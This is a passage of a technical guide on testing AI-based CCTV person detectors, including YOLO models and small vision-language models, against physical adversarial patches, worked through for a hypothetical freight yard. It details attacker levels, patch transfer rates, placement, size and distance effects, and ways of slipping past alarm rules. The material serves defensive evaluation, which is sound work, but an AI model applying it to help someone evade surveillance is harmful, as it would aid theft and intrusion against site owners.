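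These conditions mean that a patch can prevent an alarm without hiding the person completely. If it interrupts detection often enough, the person may never reach the required time. If it makes the detector draw a box around only the upper body, the software may place the person's feet outside the zone. A test that only counts boxes might miss either failure.

The operator is the last stage. CPNI describes a "blank screen" arrangement, in which the monitor shows video only after an alarm, and recommends that somebody still look at every perimeter view once every five minutes to catch a slow attack. If each look lasts five seconds, as CPNI assumes, it would overlap with a ten-second crossing about one time in 20. Even then, the operator might miss an intruder who appears too small on the screen. CPNI says a person must fill at least 10% of the screen height for an operator to detect them, or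 20% on a screen split into four views.

The "Test alarm" button in the Axis software generates an event as if a rule had triggered. Pressing it checks the siren, the message and the operator's response, but bypasses every stage that a patch can disrupt. A successful drill therefore does not prove that this whole chain works, though owners sometimes assume it does.

### Four questions about the attack

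Once the owner has described the system, the research literature can help describe the attack. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) reviews this literature and classifies attacks in four ways, each of which suggests a question to ask about the site.

| Part of the taxonomy | What varies | Question for the owner | Freight yard |
|---|---|---|---|
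| Persistence over time | Whether the system acts on single frames or on evidence gathered over many | How long must an attack keep working to prevent an alarm? | Most of a ten-second crossing, or about 50 analysed frames |
| Sensing channel | Visible light, thermal infrared, or both | Which sensors would the attacker have to defeat together? | Visible light only |
| Carrier | Printed patch, garment, heated or switchable material | What could someone bring or attach here without being stopped? | Board, jacket, poster, trailer side |
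| Operational objective | Hiding, false detections, identity errors, evasion of two sensors at once | Which failure would do the most harm? | A missed intrusion |

Dela Cruz and colleagues also sort tests into five successive stages. The first two are digital tests on single frames and short-range tests with printed patches. The later stages add changes of distance and camera, then tracking over many frames, and finally visible and thermal sensors together. Most papers cover the early stages, and far fewer cover all five. A published success rate is therefore seldom enough to answer all four questions, even when the detector is the same as the site's.

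What a camera detects can change with the time of day. CPNI notes that day/night cameras can work under infrared lamps and that black-and-white sensors do not show colour, so a pattern that relies on colour may lose its effect after dark. Thermal cameras form images from heat, so ordinary ink may barely show up. Dela Cruz and colleagues describe attacks designed for thermal cameras, including heated bulbs and infrared clothing, and others that work on visible and thermal cameras together. A thermal camera is a useful second check, but an attack may still defeat both.

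The description should also cover lighting. CPNI's minimum for a perimeter is 3 lux, whereas Axis recommends at least 50 lux across the detection area for a day-and-night camera under artificial light. A site lit to CPNI's older guidance could be too dark for its newer software. The freight yard's floodlights meet the higher figure, and its cameras stay in colour all night.

### What can carry a patch

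The carrier determines how the pattern moves and who might notice it. A rigid board stays flat, but the person has to hold it towards the camera. A jacket leaves the hands free but creases as the wearer walks. *DAP* (Guesmi et al., 2024) added simulated creases when computing its clothing patch. The patch succeeded up to 82% of the time in digital tests against YOLOv7, and 65% of the time in physical tests against YOLOv3-tiny on smart cameras. Because the detectors differ, the gap does not measure how much less effective the patch is on cloth than on screen.

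A patch on someone's chest is also of little use against a camera behind them. CPNI advises positioning cameras so that their images overlap and each mounting position is visible to another camera. The owner should therefore mark on the site plan how many cameras cover each part of the zone, and from which directions.

Some carriers can change during an intrusion. Dela Cruz and colleagues cite heat-activated clothing and patches that work only when triggered. Both can look harmless until the wearer switches them on. This matters mainly at a staffed entrance, where a guard might stop someone wearing a strange pattern but let someone in a plain jacket through.

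### Ranking the harms

According to ProtectUK, site cameras are usually used to deter and detect intruders, verify alarms, track people who get in, and record evidence. A patch can undermine several of these uses, so the site owner has to decide which failures matter most before choosing what to measure.

In the freight yard a missed intrusion comes first, because thieves could be gone with a trailer's cargo before a guard arrives.

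The yard's owner ranks failing to detect a person in danger second among the harms. A driver who enters at night without permission and falls may need help quickly, and the owner may have legal duties towards them. This could be worse than a theft, but the yard's system wasn't designed to find people lying on the ground. Software with the conditions in the Axis manual wouldn't find them either, because a person who has collapsed is neither upright nor moving. The owner should address this risk by other means. At a railway platform or public square where the cameras are meant to spot people in trouble, this harm should rank first.

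False alarms come third. CPNI says that most perimeter detection systems should produce fewer than 10 per kilometre per day, because operators who get too many become complacent and begin to ignore real alarms. The yard's fence is 600 metres long, so its limit is about six a day. A pattern that caused one false alarm an hour would exceed that in a single night. The operator might then ask the installer to exclude that part of the image from detection, and the blind spot would remain after the pattern had gone. The risk depends on the alarm rule, because a motionless printed figure may not cause false alarms if the software reports only moving objects.

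Swapped identities are the lowest priority here. A tracker gives each person a number, and an attack may cause it to swap two people's numbers or give one person a new number partway across the scene. This hardly matters in an empty yard, where any person should raise the alarm, but it would matter in a station that uses a loitering rule, because someone whose number changes may appear to have just arrived.

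### Why open ground differs from a doorway

People passing through a doorway are all at nearly the same distance from the camera and usually face it, and the owner controls the lighting and the walls behind them. Many physical tests of patches use similar conditions. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* reports that its patch was most effective at 1 to 1.5 metres, with the wearer turned no more than 30 degrees to either side. In the freight yard, the crossings are 5 to 40 metres from the camera.

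*AdvScene* (2026) starts from a deployed patch, a single printed pattern that the attacker fixes to an object and cannot change afterwards. The distance, the horizontal and vertical viewing angles, the camera's pose and the surroundings all vary, which affects how many pixels the pattern covers, how distorted it looks and whether the object hides part of it. Earlier patches allowed for less of this variation. For example, Thys and colleagues computed theirs using changes such as rotation by up to 20 degrees each way, but these do not imitate the view down from a tall mast.

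*AdvScene* studies mostly static scenes, so a tester of open ground has to allow separately for crowds and weather. Axis warns that heavy rain or snow can reduce the detection distance, and that accuracy can suffer when foliage hides people's legs or people overlap in a crowd. It also says someone walking straight towards the camera takes longer to detect than someone crossing its view. These conditions weaken ordinary detection as well as altering the patch, so the tester needs to repeat the test without the patch in each condition for comparison.

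IEC's *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2026), an international standard for testing video analytics, provides terms for this part of the description. It distinguishes sterile zones, where nobody should be, from non-sterile ones, and has a separate scenario for doorway surveillance. Its difficulty criteria include night, cloud, camera shake and obscuration. These all occur without an attacker, so the owner has to add adversarial patches to the list. The standard also separates core capabilities, such as classifying an object, from complex ones, such as detecting loitering or a perimeter intrusion. The freight yard depends on complex capabilities, which a test of the detector alone would not cover.

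Open ground also contains surfaces that the owner does not control. Nguyen and colleagues describe a patch by Liu and colleagues that was meant to make the detector miss every object in an image, wherever in the image the patch was placed. If a printed version worked at a site, an attacker could hang it on a neighbour's wall in view of the camera and walk past without carrying a patch. In the freight yard, the trailers inside the fence are a harder problem because they belong to other companies, arrive with their own artwork and park in a different order every night. The owner should photograph each camera's view and mark every surface on which someone else could place a large picture.

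### Three levels of attacker

NIST's white-box, grey-box and black-box categories describe in general terms how much an attacker knows about a model. The owner of a particular site needs to ask who could have that knowledge and how they would get it.

| Attacker | What they know about the site's model | What they can plausibly obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Only that software watches the cameras | A patterned garment on sale, or a patch computed on public detectors |
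| Informed attacker | The product or the detector family, but not the trained parameters | A public model from the same family, and perhaps the same product to rehearse against |
| Insider | The exact model and its settings | A copy of the model, through the supplier, the installer or a leak |

An informed attacker could learn the product's name from a sign on the fence, a public tender or a supplier's customer story. Many systems can draw a rectangle around each person they detect, so an attacker who buys the product to rehearse can see immediately whether a pattern works, but not by what margin. If the product is on general sale, a level 2 test should therefore give the attacker a fair chance to rehearse.

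*UV-Attack* (2025), which computes patterns for clothing on moving people, gives some idea of how much an attacker gains from knowing the detector. It reached a success rate of 92.7% against a version of R-CNN, and 49.5% against YOLOv8 when the attacker had no access to that model. Part of the difference may come from the detectors themselves. Still, a rate near one half without access is high enough that an owner should take less informed attackers seriously.

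NIST's definition of a white-box attack includes knowledge of any defences in use, so the owner should record whether the insider knows about those too. The owner should record what each attacker knows about the site as well as the model, because a delivery driver may know nothing about the detector but can see where the cameras point and where the floodlights leave shadows.

### The freight yard's threat description

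The completed description fits on one page. The owner has marked missing facts as unknown, because a guess would become a false assumption in the test.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Site and hours | Freight yard with a 600-metre fence; no staff from 20:00 to 06:00 |
| Asset and loss | Cargo in parked trailers; thieves could leave before a guard arrives |
| Monitored zone | Open strip between fence and trailers, 5 to 40 metres from the camera |
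| Event that should raise an alarm | Any person in the strip during closed hours |
| Cameras | Fixed, visible light, 3,840 pixels wide, 60-degree horizontal view; overlap between cameras still to be mapped |
| Lighting | Floodlights, at least 50 lux across the strip; colour images all night |
| Image processing | Resized to 640 pixels wide; five frames per second; compression before analysis unknown |
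| Detector | YOLO family, retrained by the supplier; version and confidence threshold unknown |
| Tracker and alarm rule | Person in zone for a minimum time; exact time and handling of missed frames unknown |
| Human response | Remote operator sees video after an alarm; guard arrives in 25 minutes |
| Independent sensors | None |
| Crossing | About ten seconds, on foot, by one person |
| Patch and carriers | 40 cm square, on a board or the front of a jacket; posters and trailer sides noted for later tests |
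| Attackers | Main case: informed attacker who has visited by day. Worst case: insider from the supplier or installer. Also test: outsider with a garment bought online |
| Harms, in order | Missed intrusion; missed person in danger; false alarms; swapped identities |
| Difficult conditions | Rain, fog, glare from headlights, people partly hidden by trailers |
| What success looks like | An alarm on nearly every crossing, with or without a patch; the owner sets the figure before the trials |

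## Choosing the patches to test with

The freight yard's three attackers would each bring a different patch: one on a garment bought online, one computed using a public detector, and one computed using the yard's own model. The test set has to represent all three. A vulnerable system could pass a test that used only old published patterns, because those patterns target detectors the yard doesn't use. Large patches pasted flat onto photographs would defeat nearly every detector, so the owner would learn little about the yard from testing with only those.

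### Three published collections

An evaluator can start from published collections of patches. Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) photographed printed patches in public places for *APRICOT*. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) compiled the GAP set in *NAPGuard* to train and test software that finds patches in images. Zheng and colleagues built APDE, the largest of the three, for their benchmark of defences.

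| Collection | Patches | Images | Form | Purpose of the patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APRICOT | 60 | 1,011 | Printed, then photographed with phones | Make one of three detectors report an object that is not there |
| GAP | 25 | 9,266 | Pasted into photographs | Hide people |
| APDE | 94 | 94,000 | Pasted into photographs | Nearly all hide people from one of 11 detectors |

For APRICOT, 20 volunteers each took three patches, about 25 cm across, to at least five public places and photographed them from various distances and angles. The patches imitate ten kinds of object, including apples, clocks and suitcases, and only six of the 60 imitate a person. They are therefore of little use for testing a hiding attack, but they allow a comparison of pasted and printed versions of the same patch. Patches computed on Faster R-CNN made that detector report the intended object in 50% of the pasted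 images and 17% of the photographs. For RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, the figures were 39% and 3%. Size probably accounts for part of the drop, because the pasted patches filled 5% to 25% of the picture and the printed ones usually filled about 2%.

GAP has a wider mix of styles, with 15 patches that look like ordinary pictures and 10 that do not. But most of its images carry one of six patches from a single attack method, T-SEA, so an average over the whole set mainly reflects results against T-SEA. It also has few images without a patch. *SpaNN* (2025) reports 22 clean and 828 patched images in one part of the test set, and 16 clean and 584 patched in another. To measure how often a system raises false alarms, an evaluator has to add ordinary images from the site.

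APDE gives the fairest comparison between detectors. According to Zheng and colleagues, 88 of its 94 patches come from applying the same eight attack methods to all 11 detectors. The newest detector is YOLOv7, from 2022. The group tested appearing attacks with a single patch computed on YOLOv2. It made YOLOv2 detect people in empty scenes (an AP of 35.4, where higher means a stronger attack) but hardly affected Mask R-CNN (1.8).

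Both pasted collections use images only 416 pixels square, so their results may not apply to higher-resolution cameras. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested the NAPGuard patch finder on the INRIA pedestrian photographs and on four high-resolution collections. NAPGuard's AP for finding patches fell from 99 on INRIA to between 43 and 58 on the high-resolution collections.

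These collections are best for screening many patches before printing a few. Screening is worthwhile because patches vary widely in effectiveness, even against one detector. When *NAPGuard* compared eight patches on YOLOv5 with no defence, AP ranged from 1.2 with a T-SEA patch to 74.6 with a flower pattern. A tester who used only the flower pattern would have thought YOLOv5 fairly robust.

### The worst case and the likelier one

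APDE's patches are white-box, and the yard's owner also needs to test with a white-box patch as the worst case. If the system still detects people carrying one, attackers who know less about the system will probably do no better. But if it fails, the owner learns little about the threat from an ordinary thief, who must rely on a patch made against another model transferring to this one.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a white-box patch raises the failure rate of each of two systems by 60 percentage points. A patch computed on a public detector raises it by 3 points on the first system and 45 on the second. The first owner's main task is to control who can obtain the model. The second owner's problem is more urgent, because a stranger could defeat the system with a patch computed on a downloaded detector. A report needs both figures, because the white-box figure alone would make the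 two systems look the same, and the transfer figure alone would hide the first system's exposure to an insider.

The owner needs the supplier's help to get a white-box result. The supplier can run the test itself, or let an outside laboratory use the model under contract. If the supplier refuses, the owner should record the insider case as untested, because a patch made for the public version of YOLO is not a white-box patch for a retrained version.

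Testing with old adversarial patterns can make a detector seem safer than it is. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) found this by accident in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*. Some of their test photographs showed people wearing adversarial T-shirts designed for older detectors. All 11 models in the study still detected between 95% and 100% of the people in the 41 photographs set aside for testing. When the researchers pasted on new patches, each computed on the model under attack, YOLO11 and YOLO26 missed every person in those photographs whom they had detected when a plain grey square was used instead.

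A patch may also have no effect because the test is faulty. The printer might have changed its colours, or the software might have pasted it at the wrong size. The evaluator can check by running the same patched images through the public detector the patch was computed on. If the patch fails there too, the evaluator can't conclude anything about the yard's system from the result.

### Transfer to current detectors

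*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, from April 2026, reports one of the broadest recent transfer tests, covering eight detectors, including YOLOv8, YOLOv9 and Faster R-CNN. The researchers computed a patch on each detector, pasted it onto people in two photograph collections and ran all eight detectors on the results. Like the Leuven group, they set each detector's score without a patch at 100.

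The paper's text and table headings disagree about which axis shows the detector under attack. The text's version is more plausible, because the headings would mean that a patch computed on the old YOLOv2 beats almost everything newer. On that reading, the pedestrian photographs gave these results:

| Detector under attack | AP with its own patch | AP with patches from the other seven |
|---|---|---|
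| YOLOv8 | 7.4 | 12.4 to 20.7 |
| YOLOv9 | 7.0 | 14.8 to 25.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 28.4 | 32.2 to 44.3 |

No score in the full table exceeds 45 on either reading, but this may overstate how easily patches transfer between detectors. The table has no row for a plain board, so some of the loss may come from covering the body. On the pedestrian photographs, the patch computed on YOLOv2 harmed YOLOv5 more than YOLOv5's own patch did, so a white-box patch is not necessarily the worst case.

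*AdvSerial*, which concentrates on cameras mounted high up, gives nearly the opposite impression. It tested six earlier published patches, all computed on YOLOv2, against small versions of YOLOv8, YOLOv10 and YOLOv12, and the detectors still found 92% to 98% of the people. The paper's own patch, also computed on YOLOv2, worked better against YOLOv8 and YOLOv10, which found 64% and 67%, but YOLOv12 still found 92%.

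A patch computed on YOLOv2 hid people almost completely from YOLOv8 in one study and had little effect in the other. The studies used different patches, images and measures. *AdvSerial* also puts its patterns on clothing seen from above, while the April study pasted them onto photographs. The yard's cameras view people from above too, so *AdvSerial* is probably the better guide there. But the results differ so much that no published transfer rate can replace a test of the yard's own system.

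*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) falls between the two. Its camouflage-like patterns cut AP by about 37% on average across several YOLO versions. The baseline was reference patterns rather than unpatched people, so the figure already excludes much of the effect of covering the body.

Results for transfer between detector families are less consistent. In its main comparison, *AdvSerial* reports the low success rates for patches from YOLO models against Faster R-CNN, but another of its tables gives 79% for its own patch computed on YOLOv2. Success also varied with the direction of transfer. In the same paper, patches from YOLO models succeeded 16% to 62% of the time against the transformer-based Deformable DETR, while a patch from Deformable DETR succeeded about 74% of the time against YOLO models. A test set of patches computed only on YOLO models could therefore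 miss a patch from another detector family that works well against YOLO.

In *Vision Transformers*, Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025) retrained four vision transformers to classify whether a picture shows a person. These models cut an image into small squares and learn how the squares relate across the whole picture. The group then attacked the models with a method first developed for YOLO-type detectors. The attack succeeded on 40%, 65%, 66% and 99.97% of the pictures of people, depending on the model.

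Cools and colleagues describe this as transfer between architectures, but they seem to have computed a new patch for each target model, since they list a separate number of optimisation steps for each. If so, the study is good evidence that the attack method works on transformers, but weak evidence that a patch printed for a YOLO camera would also fool a transformer. The patches covered 30% to 60% of the picture, and the group did not compare them with plain or random patterns, so many of the errors could be due to the person being covered.

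### Detectors that respond to text prompts

Some newer detectors can detect whatever a written prompt describes. Vision-language models (VLMs), which take both images and text as input, can also locate a person and return the coordinates of a box around them. Liang and colleagues tested both kinds because small VLMs can now run on devices with little computing power, which have so far used ordinary detectors. They computed a white-box patch for each of 11 models and pasted it over the middle of the person.

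Their measure differs slightly from attack gain. They first paste on a grey square the same size as the patch and discard every picture in which the model fails to locate the person. The score is the share of the remaining pictures in which the patch makes the model fail. If the model fails on 10 of 100 pictures with the grey square and on 45 of the other 90 with the patch, the score is 50%.

| Type of model | Pictures in which the patch caused a failure |
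|---|---|
| Ordinary detectors | YOLO11 78%, YOLO26 65%, RT-DETRv2 62% |
| Text-prompted detectors | Grounding DINO 64% and 55% (two sizes), YOLO-World 18% |
| Small VLMs | InternVL3 58%, PaliGemma 2 55%, Qwen3-VL 20%, LFM2.5-VL 14%, MiniCPM-V 9% |

The ranges overlap, so replacing a detector with a VLM does not by itself protect a site. MiniCPM-V's low figure also depends on the prompt. With the same patch, its failures rose from 9% to 43% when the request to find the person was worded differently. Anyone testing such a system needs the exact prompt it uses, and should repeat the test if the supplier changes the wording.

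The models also fail in different ways. Ordinary detectors mostly returned no box, while Qwen3-VL always returned one but sometimes put it in the wrong place. At a guarded yard, a missing box is usually more dangerous because it raises no alarm, while a misplaced box may still fall inside the zone and trigger an alarm. Liang and colleagues, however, consider the misplaced box more dangerous, because other software may rely on it, whereas a missing box is a visible failure.

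All the attacks were digital and white-box, so they show how vulnerable each model can be when an attacker has a copy of it, but not whether a patch printed for YOLO would work on a camera that runs a VLM. If the yard's supplier ever switches to a VLM, the owner will need to test YOLO patches on it separately.

### Position and size

The largest study of where to put a patch is *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi, 2025), which used the classifier ResNet-50. The researchers built a dataset called PatchMap by pasting ten published patches, at three sizes and many positions, onto all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They ran the classifier more than 100 million times, but this covered less than 1% of the roughly 19 billion placements that their grid allows.

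Position made a clear difference. When Kimhi and colleagues placed one patch, covering about 5% of the picture, at random, it changed the label of 39% of the images that ResNet-50 had classified correctly. Placing it over the object raised this to 46%. For 84% of the images, at least one position in the dataset worked, but that figure overstates the patch's effect. With so many attempts per picture, even a plain square might change the label when the classifier is uncertain, and the study reports no plain square for comparison.

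For CCTV, the lesson is to test more than one position on the body and report the worst result separately from the average. The percentages do not carry over, because any wrong label counts as a success against a classifier, whereas a hiding attack has to suppress every box around the person. An intruder can also choose where on the body to hold a board, but not where it will appear in the image while crossing the yard.

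Patches that were not optimised against detectors tend to have little effect on them. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), such patches lowered the mean average precision of Faster R-CNN and four recent YOLO versions by only 3 to 4.4 points. Adding image noise to the patched pictures caused a much larger drop, with YOLOv8 falling from 33.4 to 15.9. The comparison does not report results for noise alone, so it is unclear how much the patch contributed. Camera images are also noisier at night, so noise could make a patch seem more effective in night tests.

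Published tests differ from the yard most in patch size. A patch 40 cm square spans about 23% of the height of someone 1.75 metres tall, and a pasted version should keep that proportion. In the 640-pixel-wide image that reaches the yard's detector, the patch is about 44 pixels wide at 5 metres and less than 6 at 40 metres. Even at 5 metres it covers less than 1% of a widescreen image. Liang and colleagues and Braunegg and colleagues both found that larger patches generally work better, so results from patches that fill a third of the picture will usually exaggerate the danger. The evaluator should still include one board larger than 40 cm, as big as a person could carry across the strip, because an intruder need not use the standard size.

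### Patterns that look natural

Some attack methods produce patches that resemble a dog, a flower or a cartoon character, so that they don't look suspicious to people nearby. *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) asked people to rate patches as natural or unnatural, and its own patches received the ratings closest to those of real pictures.

Natural-looking patches are usually weaker. In tests by Zheng and colleagues with no defence in place, two natural-looking types left AP for people at 71 and 73, while three conspicuous types cut it to between 34 and 44. But in *NAPGuard*'s comparison on YOLOv5, a dog pattern cut AP to 35 and an abstract clothing texture only to 65, so a tester cannot judge a pattern's strength by how odd it looks.

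An intruder on foot in the empty freight yard gains little from a natural-looking patch, but one on a poster or trailer is more useful. A picture of a dog on the side of a trailer could stay in a camera's view for days without anyone asking about it. Some defences also miss natural-looking patches more often than conspicuous ones, so the set should contain at least one natural-looking patch, even if it does poorly in the first screening.

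### The freight yard's test matrix

The matrix starts with controls for the effect of covering the body. This effect differed between detectors in *AdvSerial* too, where white, grey and random patterns succeeded in 13% to 17% of attempts against YOLOv2 but only about 6% against Faster R-CNN. Every patch needs a plain version of the same size, on the same carrier and in the same position.

| Test item | Attacker or purpose | What it tests |
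|---|---|---|
| No patch | Baseline | How often the system misses ordinary people |
| Plain grey board and plain jacket | Control | The effect of covering part of the body |
| Board with an ordinary busy picture | Control | Whether any bold pattern has the same effect |
| Two patterned garments on sale | Outsider | Whether someone with no technical skill could succeed |
| Three patches from GAP or APDE | Outsider | Whether older published patterns still work |
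| Three patches computed on different recent YOLO versions | Informed attacker | Transfer within the family; this is the main case |
| One patch computed on a transformer-based detector | Informed attacker | Transfer from another family |
| Two patches computed on the supplier's retrained model | Insider | The worst case the evaluator can find |
| One natural-looking patch, on a jacket and a poster | Daytime visitor | A pattern that staff would probably leave alone |
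| The strongest transferred patch on a larger board | Informed attacker | The effect of size |
| One patch that imitates a person, on a trailer side | False alarms | Whether a fixed picture can trigger the alarm |

The published collections stop at YOLOv7, so a specialist laboratory will have to supply the newer patches. It should paste all the candidates into day and night pictures from the yard's cameras, with each hiding patch in two positions on the body. If the software's supplier allows it, the laboratory should run these pictures through the yard's software. Otherwise, it can test them on public YOLO models, which gives a rougher ranking of the patches.

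The strongest of many patches tends to look stronger in testing than it is, because some patches do well on a particular set of pictures by luck. The laboratory should therefore choose patches using one set of pictures and report results from another. APRICOT has a similar split, with six patches for development and 54 for the final test.

The yard does not need to print every item. If it can test only four in the camera trials, it should choose the grey board, the stronger of the two garments, the strongest transferred patch and the stronger white-box patch. The owner should report a separate result for each, because an average would mix patterns that anyone can buy with ones that only an insider could obtain.

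## Measuring the distances and angles at which a patch works

A board that hides someone 10 metres from one of the freight yard's cameras may have no effect at 30 metres, or when the person turns. Suppose two testers photograph the same person holding the same board. One takes most of the pictures at 10 metres and reports a 70% success rate, while the other takes most of them at 30 metres and reports 20%. Both counts are correct, but they mainly reflect where each tester asked the person to stand, and an intruder will take a different route.

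The yard's owner therefore needs to know where a patch works as well as how often. Testing the patch across a grid of distances and angles shows this, and the owner can compare the results with the routes across the strip.

### The operational envelope

A patch's operational envelope is the set of viewing conditions in which it succeeds once its maker can no longer change it. *AdvScene*, published in May 2026, writes this as

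$$E = \{\theta \in \Theta \mid S(\theta) = 1\}$$

Here θ is one combination of viewing conditions, and Θ is the full range of combinations under study. *S*(θ) is 1 if the attack succeeds under that combination and 0 if it fails. Each θ consists of nine numbers. Three give the camera's direction, three give its position relative to the object (distance, horizontal angle and vertical angle), and three give the zoom and the image's horizontal and vertical shift. A fixed CCTV camera keeps its direction and zoom constant, so in the yard it is mainly the distance, the two angles and the person's place in the picture that vary.

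Nobody can test every combination, so testers group similar conditions into bins, such as "10 to 20 metres away and turned less than 15 degrees". They take a number of pictures in each bin *B* and calculate a separate success rate for it:

$$ASR(B) = \frac{\text{pictures in } B \text{ in which the attack succeeds}}{\text{all pictures in } B}$$

The measured envelope is therefore a grid of percentages, with no sharp line between success and failure. It also depends on the confidence threshold.

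### Attack gain

Some of the misses in each bin would happen without a patch, especially far from the camera, so the tester also calculates the attack gain (AG) for each bin:

$$AG(B) = ASR_{\text{patch}}(B) - ASR_{\text{no patch}}(B)$$

The following figures are invented. The first three columns of percentages show how often the detector misses the person.

| Distance | No patch | Plain grey board | Patch | Attack gain | Patch minus grey board |
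|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 m | 1% | 3% | 62% | 61 points | 59 points |
| 10–20 m | 2% | 4% | 48% | 46 points | 44 points |
| 20–30 m | 8% | 13% | 35% | 27 points | 22 points |
| 30–40 m | 40% | 47% | 55% | 15 points | 8 points |

The patch's attack gain is higher at 10 to 20 metres than at 30 to 40, although its success rate is higher at 30 to 40. Most of the misses at the longer distance would happen without the patch, and the owner could fix them with another camera. The last column also removes the effect of covering part of the body, so the tester should report it beside the attack gain. A single average of 50% for the whole strip would hide these differences.

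Some benchmarks, such as *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022), count only the objects that the detector finds without a patch, and report the share of them that it misses with one. In the bottom row of the table, the detector finds 60 people in every 100 without a patch. If the 40 it already misses stay missed, the patch hides 15 of those 60, or 25%. The same pictures give a success rate of 55%, a *REAP*-style rate of 25% and an attack gain of 15 points, so a reader comparing two studies has to check which measure each one reports.

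### How many pixels cover the patch

Distance in metres does not determine how large a patch looks to a detector. A patch 40 metres away may look larger through a narrow lens than one 10 metres away does through a wide lens. Pixel density, the number of image pixels that cover one metre at the target's distance, takes the lens into account. For an image *N* pixels wide, a horizontal field of view α and a distance *d*,

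$$\text{width of view} = 2d\tan\left(\frac{\alpha}{2}\right), \qquad \text{pixel density} = \frac{N}{\text{width of view}}$$

The yard's cameras have a 60-degree field of view, and the tangent of 30 degrees is 0.577. At 20 metres, a camera therefore covers a width of 2 × 20 × 0.577, or about 23 metres. Its image is 3,840 pixels wide, which gives 166 pixels per metre. The software then shrinks the image to 640 pixels wide, which leaves 28 pixels per metre. A patch 40 cm wide spans about 11 pixels in the image that reaches the detector.

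| Distance | Width of view | Density in camera image | Density after resizing | Patch width in camera image | Patch width after resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 5.8 m | 665 px/m | 111 px/m | 266 px | 44 px |
| 20 m | 23.1 m | 166 px/m | 28 px/m | 67 px | 11 px |
| 40 m | 46.2 m | 83 px/m | 14 px/m | 33 px | 5.5 px |

Each doubling of the distance halves the width and height of the patch in the image, so it covers a quarter as many pixels. It covers roughly 2,000 pixels of the detector's input at 5 metres, 120 at 20 metres and 30 at 40 metres.

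These figures assume that the patch faces the camera. Turning it sideways by 60 degrees halves its apparent width, so at 20 metres it looks as narrow as a patch facing the camera at 40. A camera on a mast also looks down at the patch. If the camera is 4 metres up and the person holds the patch 1.3 metres above the ground, the downward angle is about 28 degrees from 5 metres away but only 4 degrees from 40. As the person moves away from the mast, the patch therefore looks smaller, but the camera sees it more nearly face-on.

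### The densities in IEC 62676-4

IEC 62676-4 is the international standard for planning, installing and testing video surveillance systems. In October 2025 IEC replaced the 2014 edition and redefined its pixel-density categories, from six spanning 12.5 to 1,000 pixels per metre to seven spanning 20 to 1,500. This table applies the new categories to the freight yard. Its last two columns give the greatest distance at which each image still has the required density.

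| Category | Pixels per metre | Camera image | Image that reaches the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overview | 20 | 166 m | 28 m |
| Outline | 40 | 83 m | 14 m |
| Discern | 80 | 42 m | 7 m |
| Perceive | 125 | 27 m | 4 m |
| Characterise | 250 | 13 m | 2 m |
| Validate | 500 | 7 m | 1 m |
| Scrutinise | 1,500 | 2 m | 0.4 m |

The four lowest categories are for seeing objects and their movements. "Characterise" is for judging what type of person someone is, how they walk and what they are doing. In Euro Security's *New release of IEC 62676-4* (2025), Michael Meissner, who led the project, writes that 20 pixels per metre is enough for many video analytics systems to raise an alarm on distant moving objects. Most face-recognition software needs about 500.

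The images from the yard's cameras reach "discern" across the whole strip, which ends at 40 metres. But beyond 28 metres, the image that reaches the detector falls below "overview", the lowest category. At 40 metres the detector gets 14 pixels per metre, which would have met the lowest figure in the standard's 2014 edition. An owner whose documents cite the standard should therefore check which edition they cite.

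The standard's categories give the owner and the supplier a common way to describe each test position, provided both specify whether they mean the original footage or the smaller copy that the yard's detector works on. They do not establish whether the detector will work or how many pixels a patch needs to work. Euro Security's *IEC 62676-4:2025 Sets a New Benchmark for Video Surveillance Systems* (2026) explains that the standard's test charts check the quality of live and recorded footage, whereas the detector works on the smaller copy. Software that alarms on any moving object may also need fewer pixels than a detector that has to recognise a person.

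If the supplier changed the software to analyse the full-size camera image in tiles, a person at 40 metres would be six times as tall in pixels, and the patch would be 33 pixels wide instead of 5.5. This would probably improve ordinary detection at the far end, but it could also make the patch effective at that distance, so the owner would need to repeat the test after the change.

### Why shrinking an image blurs a pattern

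A pixel can hold only one colour, so when software shrinks an image, it usually gives each new pixel a blend of the colours in the area it replaces. The same happens inside the camera when a patch is far away, because each point on the sensor collects light from a larger area of the pattern. According to *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, this colour mixing weakens a patch.

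In the yard, one pixel of the resized image covers 3.6 cm of the patch at 20 metres. A chessboard pattern of black and white squares 1 cm wide would look evenly grey, because about 13 squares would fall within each pixel. Stripes 10 cm wide would remain distinct, since each would be nearly three pixels across. At 40 metres one pixel covers 7.2 cm, so even those stripes would start to merge.

In an indoor experiment for *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) used a digital filter to remove fine detail from pictures of a scene with and without a patch. Under heavy filtering, the detector did equally well on both. The patch began to reduce detection only when the filter let more detail through.

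Coarser patterns can work from further away. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) describes photographs of printed images that the researchers had altered all over, not just in one patch. With one method of alteration, the number of altered images detected for every 100 unaltered ones rose from 45 at half a metre to 96 at 1.5 metres, so moving the camera back almost cancelled the attack. With another method, which made coarser changes, the number fell from 70 to 23 over the same distances, so the attack was stronger from further away.

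A tester who adds patches digitally should therefore paste them into the full-size camera image and let the yard's software shrink it. Pasting a sharp patch into the shrunken 640-pixel image would skip the blending and give the patch detail it would never have in use.

### Does a patch stop working at a distance?

Many published tests only cover distances well below the 5 metres to the yard's nearest crossing. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* tested a 24 cm patch, with 20 trials at each combination of distance and angle. Its longest distance was 1.5 metres, which it described as a far-range view for surveillance.

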